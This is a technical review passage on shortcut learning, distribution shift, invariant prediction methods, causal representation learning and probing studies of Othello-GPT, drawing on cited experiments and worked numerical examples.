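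Under some shifts, accuracy on the training distribution is a poor guide to accuracy after the shift. Networks that detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy on the training distribution scored between 50 per cent (chance) and 95 per cent on tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments that combined wrong labels in the training data with a misleading cue, such as the colour of handwritten digits. With enough wrong labels, models that did better on the training distribution did worse after the shift. Both results fit the argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that benchmarks where accuracy before and after the shift rise together closely often leave the harmful correlations in place. An evaluator learns more from a shift after which equally accurate models score differently.

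### The dispute over texture

A long dispute about image classifiers shows how hard it can be to break the right cue. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually classified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually classified them by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are inherently biased towards texture.

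Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the design. The supposed texture also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more of it than of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

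Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured what share of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed the pictures to reduce texture. To disrupt shape, they cut the pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels.

| Share of accuracy kept | Texture reduced | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
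|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that the older network relied mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because, by their own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial blocks, which could worsen a network's performance for other reasons. The comparison between rows is safer because people and networks were tested on the same pictures.

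The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and a normal photograph of a cat provides three units from shape and four from texture. When the two cues conflict, the network follows texture every time. When texture is removed, shape is still enough to identify the cat, so accuracy does not fall. The conflict test would suggest that the network relies entirely on texture, and the removal test would suggest that it doesn't rely on texture at all. A tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to measure which cue the network follows in a conflict or which cue it needs.

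### Shortcuts in language and multimodal models

Shortcuts can undermine even tests of causal reasoning. CLADDER, released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causal graphs and computes the answers. Since it can keep producing new questions, a model cannot simply have memorised them. However, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) reports that the questions repeat the same patterns. Many give the probability of an outcome without and with a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing those two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time.

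In the clinic example, where ulcers are more common among patients who take painkillers, the shortcut implies that giving everyone painkillers would raise the ulcer rate. That is wrong if the ulcers cause the painkiller use. The shortcut works on CLADDER only because the generator rarely produces questions of this type in which the direction of causation matters.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It reached 87 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as current language models. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Models that did well on CLADDER did no better than chance on CounterBench, which has similar wording.

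A more charitable reading of the deletion result is that a model might fill in a plausible graph and reason correctly from it. That would not explain the failure on CounterBench, though CounterBench's questions may also be harder in other ways. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLADDER data in their training text, but they cannot check this because the developers of most of these models do not publish that text. Either way, a language model must beat the random forest's score before its own score suggests causal reasoning.

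The simplest check for models that take both text and pictures is to remove the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy on average, and often described the missing picture in detail. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. This model outscored the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

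Some of the accuracy that models keep without pictures comes from guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80 per cent with pictures would keep almost a third of that score by guessing alone. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, reports the chance level, so we can correct for guessing. Removing the picture lowered average accuracy by 21 points, to 51 per cent, while chance was 26 per cent. The models therefore kept more than half of their advantage over chance. The paper attributes this to ordinary exam technique, such as ruling out implausible options, and finds no sign that the models had memorised the questions.

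Other benchmarks do require the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing it lowered the tested models' scores by 34 to 61 points, even on the easiest version of the questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found both patterns within one benchmark. Without pictures, scores barely changed on some tasks and fell by up to 60 points on others. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100 per cent without a picture.

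A high score with the pictures removed implies that the test can be passed without them. It doesn't show that a model ignores the picture when it has one. To find that out, a tester has to change the picture and keep the question the same.

### Consistency across repeats and variants

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often models are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four closely related variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. They reached 100 per cent when allowed several attempts, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

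This matters because the original theorem requires low regret under every shift, and an average can conceal regular failures. But a consistency score also falls when errors are random. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row only 61 per cent. To find a shortcut, an evaluator needs to look at the pattern of errors. If a model always counts separated mugs correctly but fails whenever they overlap, its method probably depends on the gaps between them. If it fails once in thirty tries on every variant, the errors suggest noise.

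The exam is also a selective sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores probably understate reliability on easy questions in general. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and only eight of the 544 questions concern causal and counterfactual reasoning. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about how reliably models read pictures than about whether they encode causes.

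### Designing tests that discriminate

A tester can expose a shortcut by disrupting a named cue without changing the right answer, or by keeping the cue and changing the right answer. The table shows both changes for a photograph of a cow on grass, using classifiers A and B from the first example and a third that always answers "cow".

| Change to the photograph | Right answer | A (animal's shape) | B (colour of the ground) | Always "cow" |
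|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera and weather | cow | right | right | right |
| Sand replaces the grass | cow | right | wrong | right |
| A camel replaces the cow | camel | right | wrong | wrong |

All three classifiers pass under the first change, which many robustness tests make. Changing the ground exposes B but not the classifier that ignores its input, while changing the animal exposes both.

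*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses the second kind of change. Its test includes pictures of 91 familiar animals with one extra leg, such as five-legged dogs, and asks models to count the legs. A model that relies on the usual number of legs on a dog will answer "four". *CounterCount* (2026) also contrasts the typical number of parts, such as ears or wheels, with the number in a picture, and cites many studies in which models gave the typical answer anyway.

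Tests that use edited pictures need controls, because a classifier could detect the editing and then answer the opposite of what the ground suggests. It would say "cow" when sand is pasted behind a cow and "camel" when a camel is pasted onto grass, and so pass both tests. Pasting a cow onto different grass would reveal this, because the classifier would answer "camel". The same concern applies to the shuffled pictures, whose blocks could reveal the editing, and to language models that recognise when someone is testing them.

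Testing one cue at a time can also miss redundant shortcuts. A classifier might take a majority vote between the ground, the sky and the plants. If a test breaks one of these cues, the other two outvote it, so the classifier would pass all three tests without using the animal. With ten cues, a tester would have to break 1,023 combinations. It is better to randomise all ten at once, independently of the animal, so that any rule based only on those cues performs at chance.

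That still leaves cues nobody has thought of. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to look for them in benchmarks that combine pictures and text. The designer trains a text-only model on some of the test questions and checks whether it can answer the rest. On a spatial reasoning benchmark, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn without pictures. After the designers removed some of the most predictable questions, another model's score without pictures fell from 44.7 to 32.0. The method finds only cues the chosen model can learn from text, so it would miss a visual cue such as a hospital's metal token in an X-ray.

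Success against one cue is also weak evidence of success against others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the training methods that best countered misleading cues on one benchmark did poorly on another.

Classifier A passes every test in the table with one fixed rule, so these tests can rule out a shortcut but don't provide evidence of a causal model. To get that evidence, a tester can use the two clinics with identical records and present the same painkiller user under ordinary conditions and after the clinic has given everyone painkillers. The correct guess changes in one clinic but not in the other, so no rule that uses only the patient's record and the name of the intervention can pass in both. The system also needs information about the direction of causation, either from its training or from the description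 of the clinic.

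## Training across environments: invariant predictors and causal representations

Developers can vary the environment during training as well as testing. They collect data from several hospitals, countries or experiments and look for a rule that works in all of them. Many hope that such a rule will pick out causes, because a causal mechanism should stay the same when its surroundings change. They also hope that predictors based on causes will keep working in new environments. Mathematical results support the first hope, but only under strong assumptions, and the second has done badly on real data.

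### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the link between stability and causes into a statistical test. Suppose we want to find the direct causes of a variable Y. For each set S of candidate variables, the test's hypothesis is that a single formula holds in every environment:

Y = weighted sum of the variables in S + noise

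The weights and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the variables in S. In a linear model, the full set of Y's direct causes meets these conditions as long as nobody intervenes on Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Other sets may meet them too, so the method tests every possible set and reports only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass.

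In an invented example, a hydrologist wants to know what determines a river's level L, and has records of the rainfall R and the reading G on a cheap gauge. All three figures are differences from the average. Rain raises the river, and the river's level determines the reading:

L = R + noise

G = L + noise

Both noise terms have a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in a dry valley and 4 in a wet one. The table gives the best formula for L in each valley, with its mean squared error.

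| Variables used | Dry valley | Wet valley | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 5) | no |
| R | R (error 1) | R (error 1) | yes |
| G | 0.67G (error 0.67) | 0.83G (error 0.83) | no |
| R and G | 0.5R + 0.5G (error 0.5) | 0.5R + 0.5G (error 0.5) | yes |

The method reports rainfall because it is in both sets that pass. It omits the gauge, which is in only one of them, even though the gauge improves the predictions.

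The method comes with a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with a probability of at most α, then

P(every reported variable is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α

This follows because the method reports only variables that belong to every set that passes, so if the true set of causes passes, every reported variable is a true cause. The true set fails with a probability of at most α, regardless of how many other sets the method tests or whether they pass. In simulations with α at 5 per cent, Peters and colleagues found that the method kept its rate of false selections within that limit, while the rates of all the other methods they tried reached 40 per cent or more.

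To keep this guarantee, the method often has to return no variables. With one environment, the empty set always passes, because there is nothing to compare Y's distribution with. The same happens when the environments differ only in ways that don't affect Y. If the two valleys had the same rainfall but different gauges, the river's level would have the same distribution in both, and the method would not identify rainfall as a cause. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues proved that one experiment on each variable other than Y is enough to identify all the direct causes, provided each experiment sets its variable to a value other than its usual average. Sometimes a single experiment on a well-placed cause is enough.

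They also tried the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back the deletion that would test each prediction. The method produced eight pairs of cause and effect that they could check, and six (75 per cent) were correct, compared with about 9 per cent of random guesses. The rival methods got at most two of their top eight right. When the researchers relaxed the requirement for how well the model had to fit, the score fell to 9 out of 21. Eight pairs is a small sample, and "correct" included indirect effects, but stability across environments carried causal information that ordinary correlations did not. The method yields a list of causes for only one variable at a time, which is much less than the whole graph that can be recovered under Richens and Everitt's theorem.

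### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph has only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to learn suitable features at the same time as the predictor. One part of the model computes a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w turns Φ into a prediction. Training then has the following objective:

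minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

Rₑ is the average error, or risk, in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cow photographs from two countries, where 80 per cent show green pasture in one country and 90 per cent in the other. The best weight for "green" differs between the countries, so if a representation includes it, no single classifier is best in both. The best weight for the animal's shape should be the same in both.

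Solving this problem exactly would require a separate search for the best classifier in every environment, for every candidate Φ. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If the slope is not zero, scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the predictor is not the best one there. λ is the weight of the penalty for a nonzero slope. A predictor that uses only the river gauge would incur the penalty, since the best multiple of the reading is 0.67 in the dry valley and 0.83 in the wet one.

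Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

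| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The invariant method was somewhat less accurate in training but far more accurate when the colours reversed. Its accuracy then was close to that of the network trained without colour.

However, invariant risk minimisation is less conservative than invariant causal prediction, because it selects the most accurate of the equally stable predictors. In the two valleys, the formula 0.5R + 0.5G is stable and has half the error of rainfall alone, so the method would select it. This predictor depends on the gauge and could fail badly once the gauge wore out. A third valley with a noisier gauge would reveal the problem during training, because the best weights there would be different.

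### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments the method needs. In their model, some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies across environments. The learner sees only a mixture of the two. If the mixture is linear, the method finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on environmental features even with unlimited data. There is then a predictor that uses only environmental features and has a lower training error than the right one.

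An invented example with two cues shows why. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and both the ground and the sky give some indication of which animal is in the picture. In one country, the ground points to the right animal 90 per cent of the time and the sky 80 per cent. In another, the figures are reversed. Neither cue is equally reliable in both countries, but the number of cues that point to "cow" is. When both do, the animal is a cow 97.3 per cent of the time in either country (if the cues err independently), and when only one does, it is a cow half the time. A predictor that counts cues would therefore look invariant. In a third country, where the ground is right 90 per cent of the time and the sky 60 per cent, the 97.3 per cent would drop to 93.1, showing that the predictor is not invariant. Each further environment rules out some such combinations, but each further cue makes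 new ones possible, and the incidental features in photographs far outnumber the environments available to a developer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear mixtures, there is a predictor that comes very close to the minimum of the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one in the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training, and if the correlations there are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. Invariance across the training environments therefore doesn't guarantee invariance in other environments. In the original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues could prove only for the linear case that invariance carries over to new environments, and they warned that their simple penalty can be zero for some predictors that are not invariant.

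Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, later compared it with many other methods on DomainBed, a set of image experiments. Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no method systematically did better than ordinary training on the pooled data, and that Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data. This could be because there were too few environments. It could also be because the shifts left the harmful correlations in place, as Salaudeen and colleagues found in many benchmarks, in which case ignoring those correlations would not improve performance.

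### Causal features on real data

Poor results for these algorithms might only mean that they fail to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different domains, such as groups of people or places. For each task, they sorted the available features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

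- A feature was "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The larger "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the target, including those that the target may also affect.
- A feature was "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

One task was to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. Four of the 25 features counted as causal, including education and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

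Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between the two domains for the models that used every feature than for the causal models. The causal models had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model gave the most common answer for every patient.

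The most surprising result came from the anti-causal features, which were present in five tasks. Used alone, they predicted about as well in the original domain as always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them. Invariant causal prediction reported causes in only one of six tasks, as might be expected of a conservative method.

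Part of the gap arose because some of the causal sets contained little information. In two of the intensive-care tasks, the researchers accepted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the majority answer. A model with a richer causal set can perform almost as well as one with all the features. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a clinical study, a model with 21 features selected using a causal graph explained 74.5 per cent of the variation in one outcome, against 76.1 per cent for a model with all the features. But a lack of information can't fully explain Nastl and Hardt's results, since the arguably causal sets were often nearly complete (39 of 40 features for predicting sepsis) and still brought no advantage.

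Errors in classifying features as causal or non-causal could also matter. Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn and also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where models did better in new domains without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception doesn't support the view that causal features make models more robust.

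Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, disputed what these results mean. In three tasks where causal features had done especially badly, they found that many of the supposedly causal features were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features this relation hardly changed. Since a complete causal mechanism should be stable, they concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some features or lacked data on hidden common causes. In their view, the experiment shows that the theory's assumptions did not hold in these datasets.

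They also simulated a target y that depends on a causal feature x and a group of other features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

With s set to 1 in training, the model with all features did better when s was also 1 in the test, and the causal model, which uses x alone, did better when s was −1. If b·r has a variance of 1 and is independent of x, the full model's error exceeds the noise by (1 − s)², and the causal model's by s², where s is the test value. The full model therefore does better as long as s is above ½, so the unstable relation has to lose more than half its strength before leaving it out reduces the error. (Strictly, the equation makes r a cause of y too, with an effect that changes, but the arithmetic is the same.) In a hypothetical lung cancer example in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), the causally constrained model also does worse on familiar data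 and better after the shift.

### Why a system with a causal model would also use effects

The robust models in these experiments may still have had a causal model, even though they did well without restricting themselves to causes. To see why, suppose the river gauge wears out and its noise increases. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors of the river's level. The first uses only rainfall, and the second always gives rainfall and the gauge equal weight. The third uses the causal graph, estimates how noisy the gauge has become and adjusts the weights.

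| Variance of the gauge's noise | Rainfall only | Fixed equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 25.25 | 0.99 |

The predictor with the causal model uses the gauge in every row. It gives the reading less weight as the gauge gets worse, and never does worse than a predictor that uses rainfall alone. We should therefore expect a system that understands effects to use them. Restricting a predictor to causes makes sense when a system must commit to a single rule without knowing what will change. In theory, as Nastl and Hardt explain, a predictor based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error over all interventions on the features. Another predictor may still do better on any particular shift.

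With a mild shift, as in the second row, the fixed rule beats rainfall alone and is almost as good as the predictor with the causal model. Nastl and Hardt's benchmarks probably resemble this row. They point out that if domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind stays the same, so a model that is nearly optimal in one domain will be nearly optimal in the others. The good performance of their full models is therefore weak evidence in either direction, since systems with and without a causal model would pass these tests. The last row separates all three predictors only if the evaluator also tells the system about the gauge, and even then the adjusted weights barely improve on rainfall alone. A moderate shift, such as the one in the third row, would be a better test for a causal model, because adjusting the weights there gives a clearly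 lower error than either fixed rule.

In practice, someone has to find out which effects are still reliable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of a skin cancer model that is trained on one population and has to work in another with different skin tones. The causes of the cancer give a stable but limited prediction. One symptom depends on skin tone and is no longer reliable, but another may still be. If it is, a predictor that combines it with the causes is also stable, and is more accurate than one that uses the causes alone.

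A few labelled cases from the new population can be enough to choose between candidate predictors. For linear models with plenty of data from the original population, Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of new cases needed is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors, divided by the difference in their errors. For two candidates whose errors differ by 0.05, that means tens of cases, though the theory doesn't specify a constant factor. With far fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate. Larger causal shifts produce larger differences between the candidates, so partial causal knowledge helps most when the environment has changed a lot.

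### Recovering hidden causal variables

All of this assumes that someone has already named the variables, such as "rainfall" or "obesity". Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden causal variables behind raw data such as pixels, and often the causal links between them. Richens and Everitt say their theorem justifies this research, although their proof takes the variables as given.

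Without further assumptions, the task is impossible. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, call it provably hard and cite a 2019 paper by Locatello and colleagues. A standard example shows the difficulty. Suppose a camera photographs a room with two lamps, whose brightnesses Z₁ and Z₂ vary independently around their averages, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. Now define two other variables:

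A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

A and B are also independent and have the same normal distribution. We can compute Z₁ and Z₂ from them, so A and B explain every photograph as well as the lamps do. Both descriptions predict exactly the same collection of photographs, so taking more photographs won't distinguish them. But no switch in the room changes A alone. Turning up the first lamp changes both A and B.

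Interventions provide the missing information. Suppose an experimenter takes a second batch of photographs with the first lamp's average brightness raised by 1, and a third batch with the second lamp's raised instead. In the second batch, A and B both shift by 0.71, while Z₂ does not shift. Among weighted sums of the two brightnesses, the lamps are the only pair of variables for which each intervention shifts just one. If the first lamp affects the second, an intervention on the first changes both, and the learner has to look for a description in which each experiment alters a single mechanism. Buchholz and colleagues, whose method is one of those Gamella and colleagues tested, give a proof for such cases. The proof assumes linear causal relations with Gaussian noise and one intervention on each hidden variable, but it allows the camera to transform the variables non-linearly.

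Even then, the method recovers the variables only "up to permutation and scaling", meaning that their order, units and sign are arbitrary. If the two lamps' brightnesses in one photograph are 3 and 5, a correct output could be (−10, 6), where the first number is always −2 times the second lamp's brightness and the second number is always twice the first lamp's. An output of (8, −2) would be wrong if its numbers were the sum and difference of the brightnesses, because each would mix the two lamps. A predictor can learn to convert arbitrary units, but a person who wants to know which number stands for which lamp needs information from outside the method, such as a few labelled photographs.

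### Tests where the true variables are known

Researchers mostly test these methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera, several sensors and two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angle of each polariser, so they knew the true values of all five variables behind every image. An ordinary network trained on the correct values could reliably recover all five from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

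Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the inputs. They gave the method by Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images, including 10,000 from interventions on each input. On images from a simple simulator of the tunnel, the variables it recovered had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. On the real images, the correlation was 0.29, and five runs with different random starting points produced very different causal graphs. Since the two sets of images differed mainly in the noise in the real ones, they concluded that the method is very sensitive to noise.

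A second method looks for what different measurements of the same scene have in common. It recovered the colours by comparing the images with light sensors, but could not recover the angles, even with a sensor that measured an angle almost perfectly. The remaining method uses sequences over time and a record of which input changed at each step. On average, its learned variables explained only 9 per cent of the variation in the inputs they should have matched, and only 12 per cent on simulated data.

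Gamella and colleagues checked their setup by reproducing experiments from the original papers and consulting some of the methods' developers, but they could not rule out that different network designs or more data would have helped the two methods that also failed on simulated data. They chose the causal relations between the inputs, so the experiment tests only whether the methods can handle how a real device turns inputs into images. They consider failure on such a simple system more informative than success, because a method that worked there could still fail elsewhere.

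*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the measures that researchers use to show that a method has recovered the true variables, and finds that every one of them fails in at least one common setting. This can happen when the true variables are correlated. Suppose two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and a method outputs their average twice. Each output then has a correlation of 0.97 with a true variable, which looks like near-perfect recovery, although the method hasn't separated the two variables at all. Some of the newest research is also still mainly theoretical, such as *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), whose stated primary focus is identifiability theory.

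### Whether recovered variables improve robustness

The light tunnel tests measured how well each method recovered the inputs, but not whether the recovered variables made later predictions more robust. The experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues come closer to measuring both. In simulations with known causal weights, invariant risk minimisation estimated those weights more accurately than ordinary training did and gave less weight to effects of the target. With the coloured digits, it relied less on colour and gained about 50 percentage points of accuracy in the test environment. But the researchers had designed that environment to reverse the relationship between colour and label. Ordinary training could also already use the digits' shapes, and it did even better than invariant risk minimisation when colour was removed from the images.

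On Nastl and Hardt's tasks, which involve natural shifts, invariant risk minimisation and related methods performed much like standard models trained on hand-picked causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have extracted similar features, or may just have predicted poorly. If they did find causal features, they were still no more robust than models trained on all the features. The evidence so far therefore favours causal features when a strong incidental correlation breaks or reverses, and ordinary training when the shift is mild.

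## Probing studies and tests of implicit world models

Causal representation learning tries to make a network learn the right variables. Other researchers look for those variables inside a network that already performs well after ordinary training. They often use games and maps because the true state of the environment is known at every step. Their probes usually find that state, but some networks that encode it are very robust and others are very fragile.

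### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The lists contained only the square of each move, not the state of the board or the rules.

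After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent even in the trained network.

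To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose they wanted the network to treat a white disc on E6 as black:

1. They ran the network on a list of moves as far as a middle layer.
2. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe for E6 reported "black".
3. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because the network partly restored the original disc from information that the first edit had missed.
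4. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Over 1,000 edited boards, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Predictions for the unedited boards, scored against the edited ones, would have averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. No list of moves in the training data led to such a board, so memorised links between games and moves cannot easily explain this result. It is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probes decode. But that information covers only the present board, so it is not yet a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

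### Ownership and colour

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes also work if they classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Accuracy reached 99.6 per cent with these labels, compared with 75 per cent with "black" and "white".

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. If we write owner and turn as +1 or −1, the colour is their product, and no weighted sum of the two can reproduce it. A linear probe that classified every empty square correctly (about 53 per cent of squares) but did no better than chance on disc colour would be about 76 per cent accurate, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured. The earlier nonlinear probes therefore probably did a small part of the computation themselves, by combining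 owner and turn.

The new labels also made it simpler to edit the board. The researchers added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations, which resulted in 0.10 errors per board when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Another linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" vector for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per board. The network therefore also uses information about the effect of a move, but only a move that has already happened.

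### A board computed by local rules

Othello-GPT seems to rely on many separate rules for flipping discs, rather than the single rule for the whole board that a programmer would write. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. The neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Detecting the same pattern elsewhere on the board requires other neurons.

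Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees that predicted each neuron's activation from the board. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then disabled the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the pattern, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore have the predicted effect, but the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of positions with the pattern, so other mechanisms must contribute.

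Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identified the full board. They suggest that simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit, so the network may have several circuits for the same job, as other networks do.

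A network can therefore use the right variable and still compute it with a patchwork of rules. Such a network may perform well on unfamiliar Othello games. It would probably be harder to adapt to a change in the rules of Othello, because the network has no single rule for flipping discs that could be adjusted.

### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. If errors on the two moves were independent, the rate would have been below 0.2 per cent, so accuracy on recorded games may overstate how well models continue from their own moves.

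Yuan and Søgaard also distrusted probes, partly because probes can pick up spurious correlations. They instead compared the models' activations and found that a linear mapping could closely align one model's activations with another's. This is evidence that different designs learn similar features, but not that any of them uses those features to choose moves.

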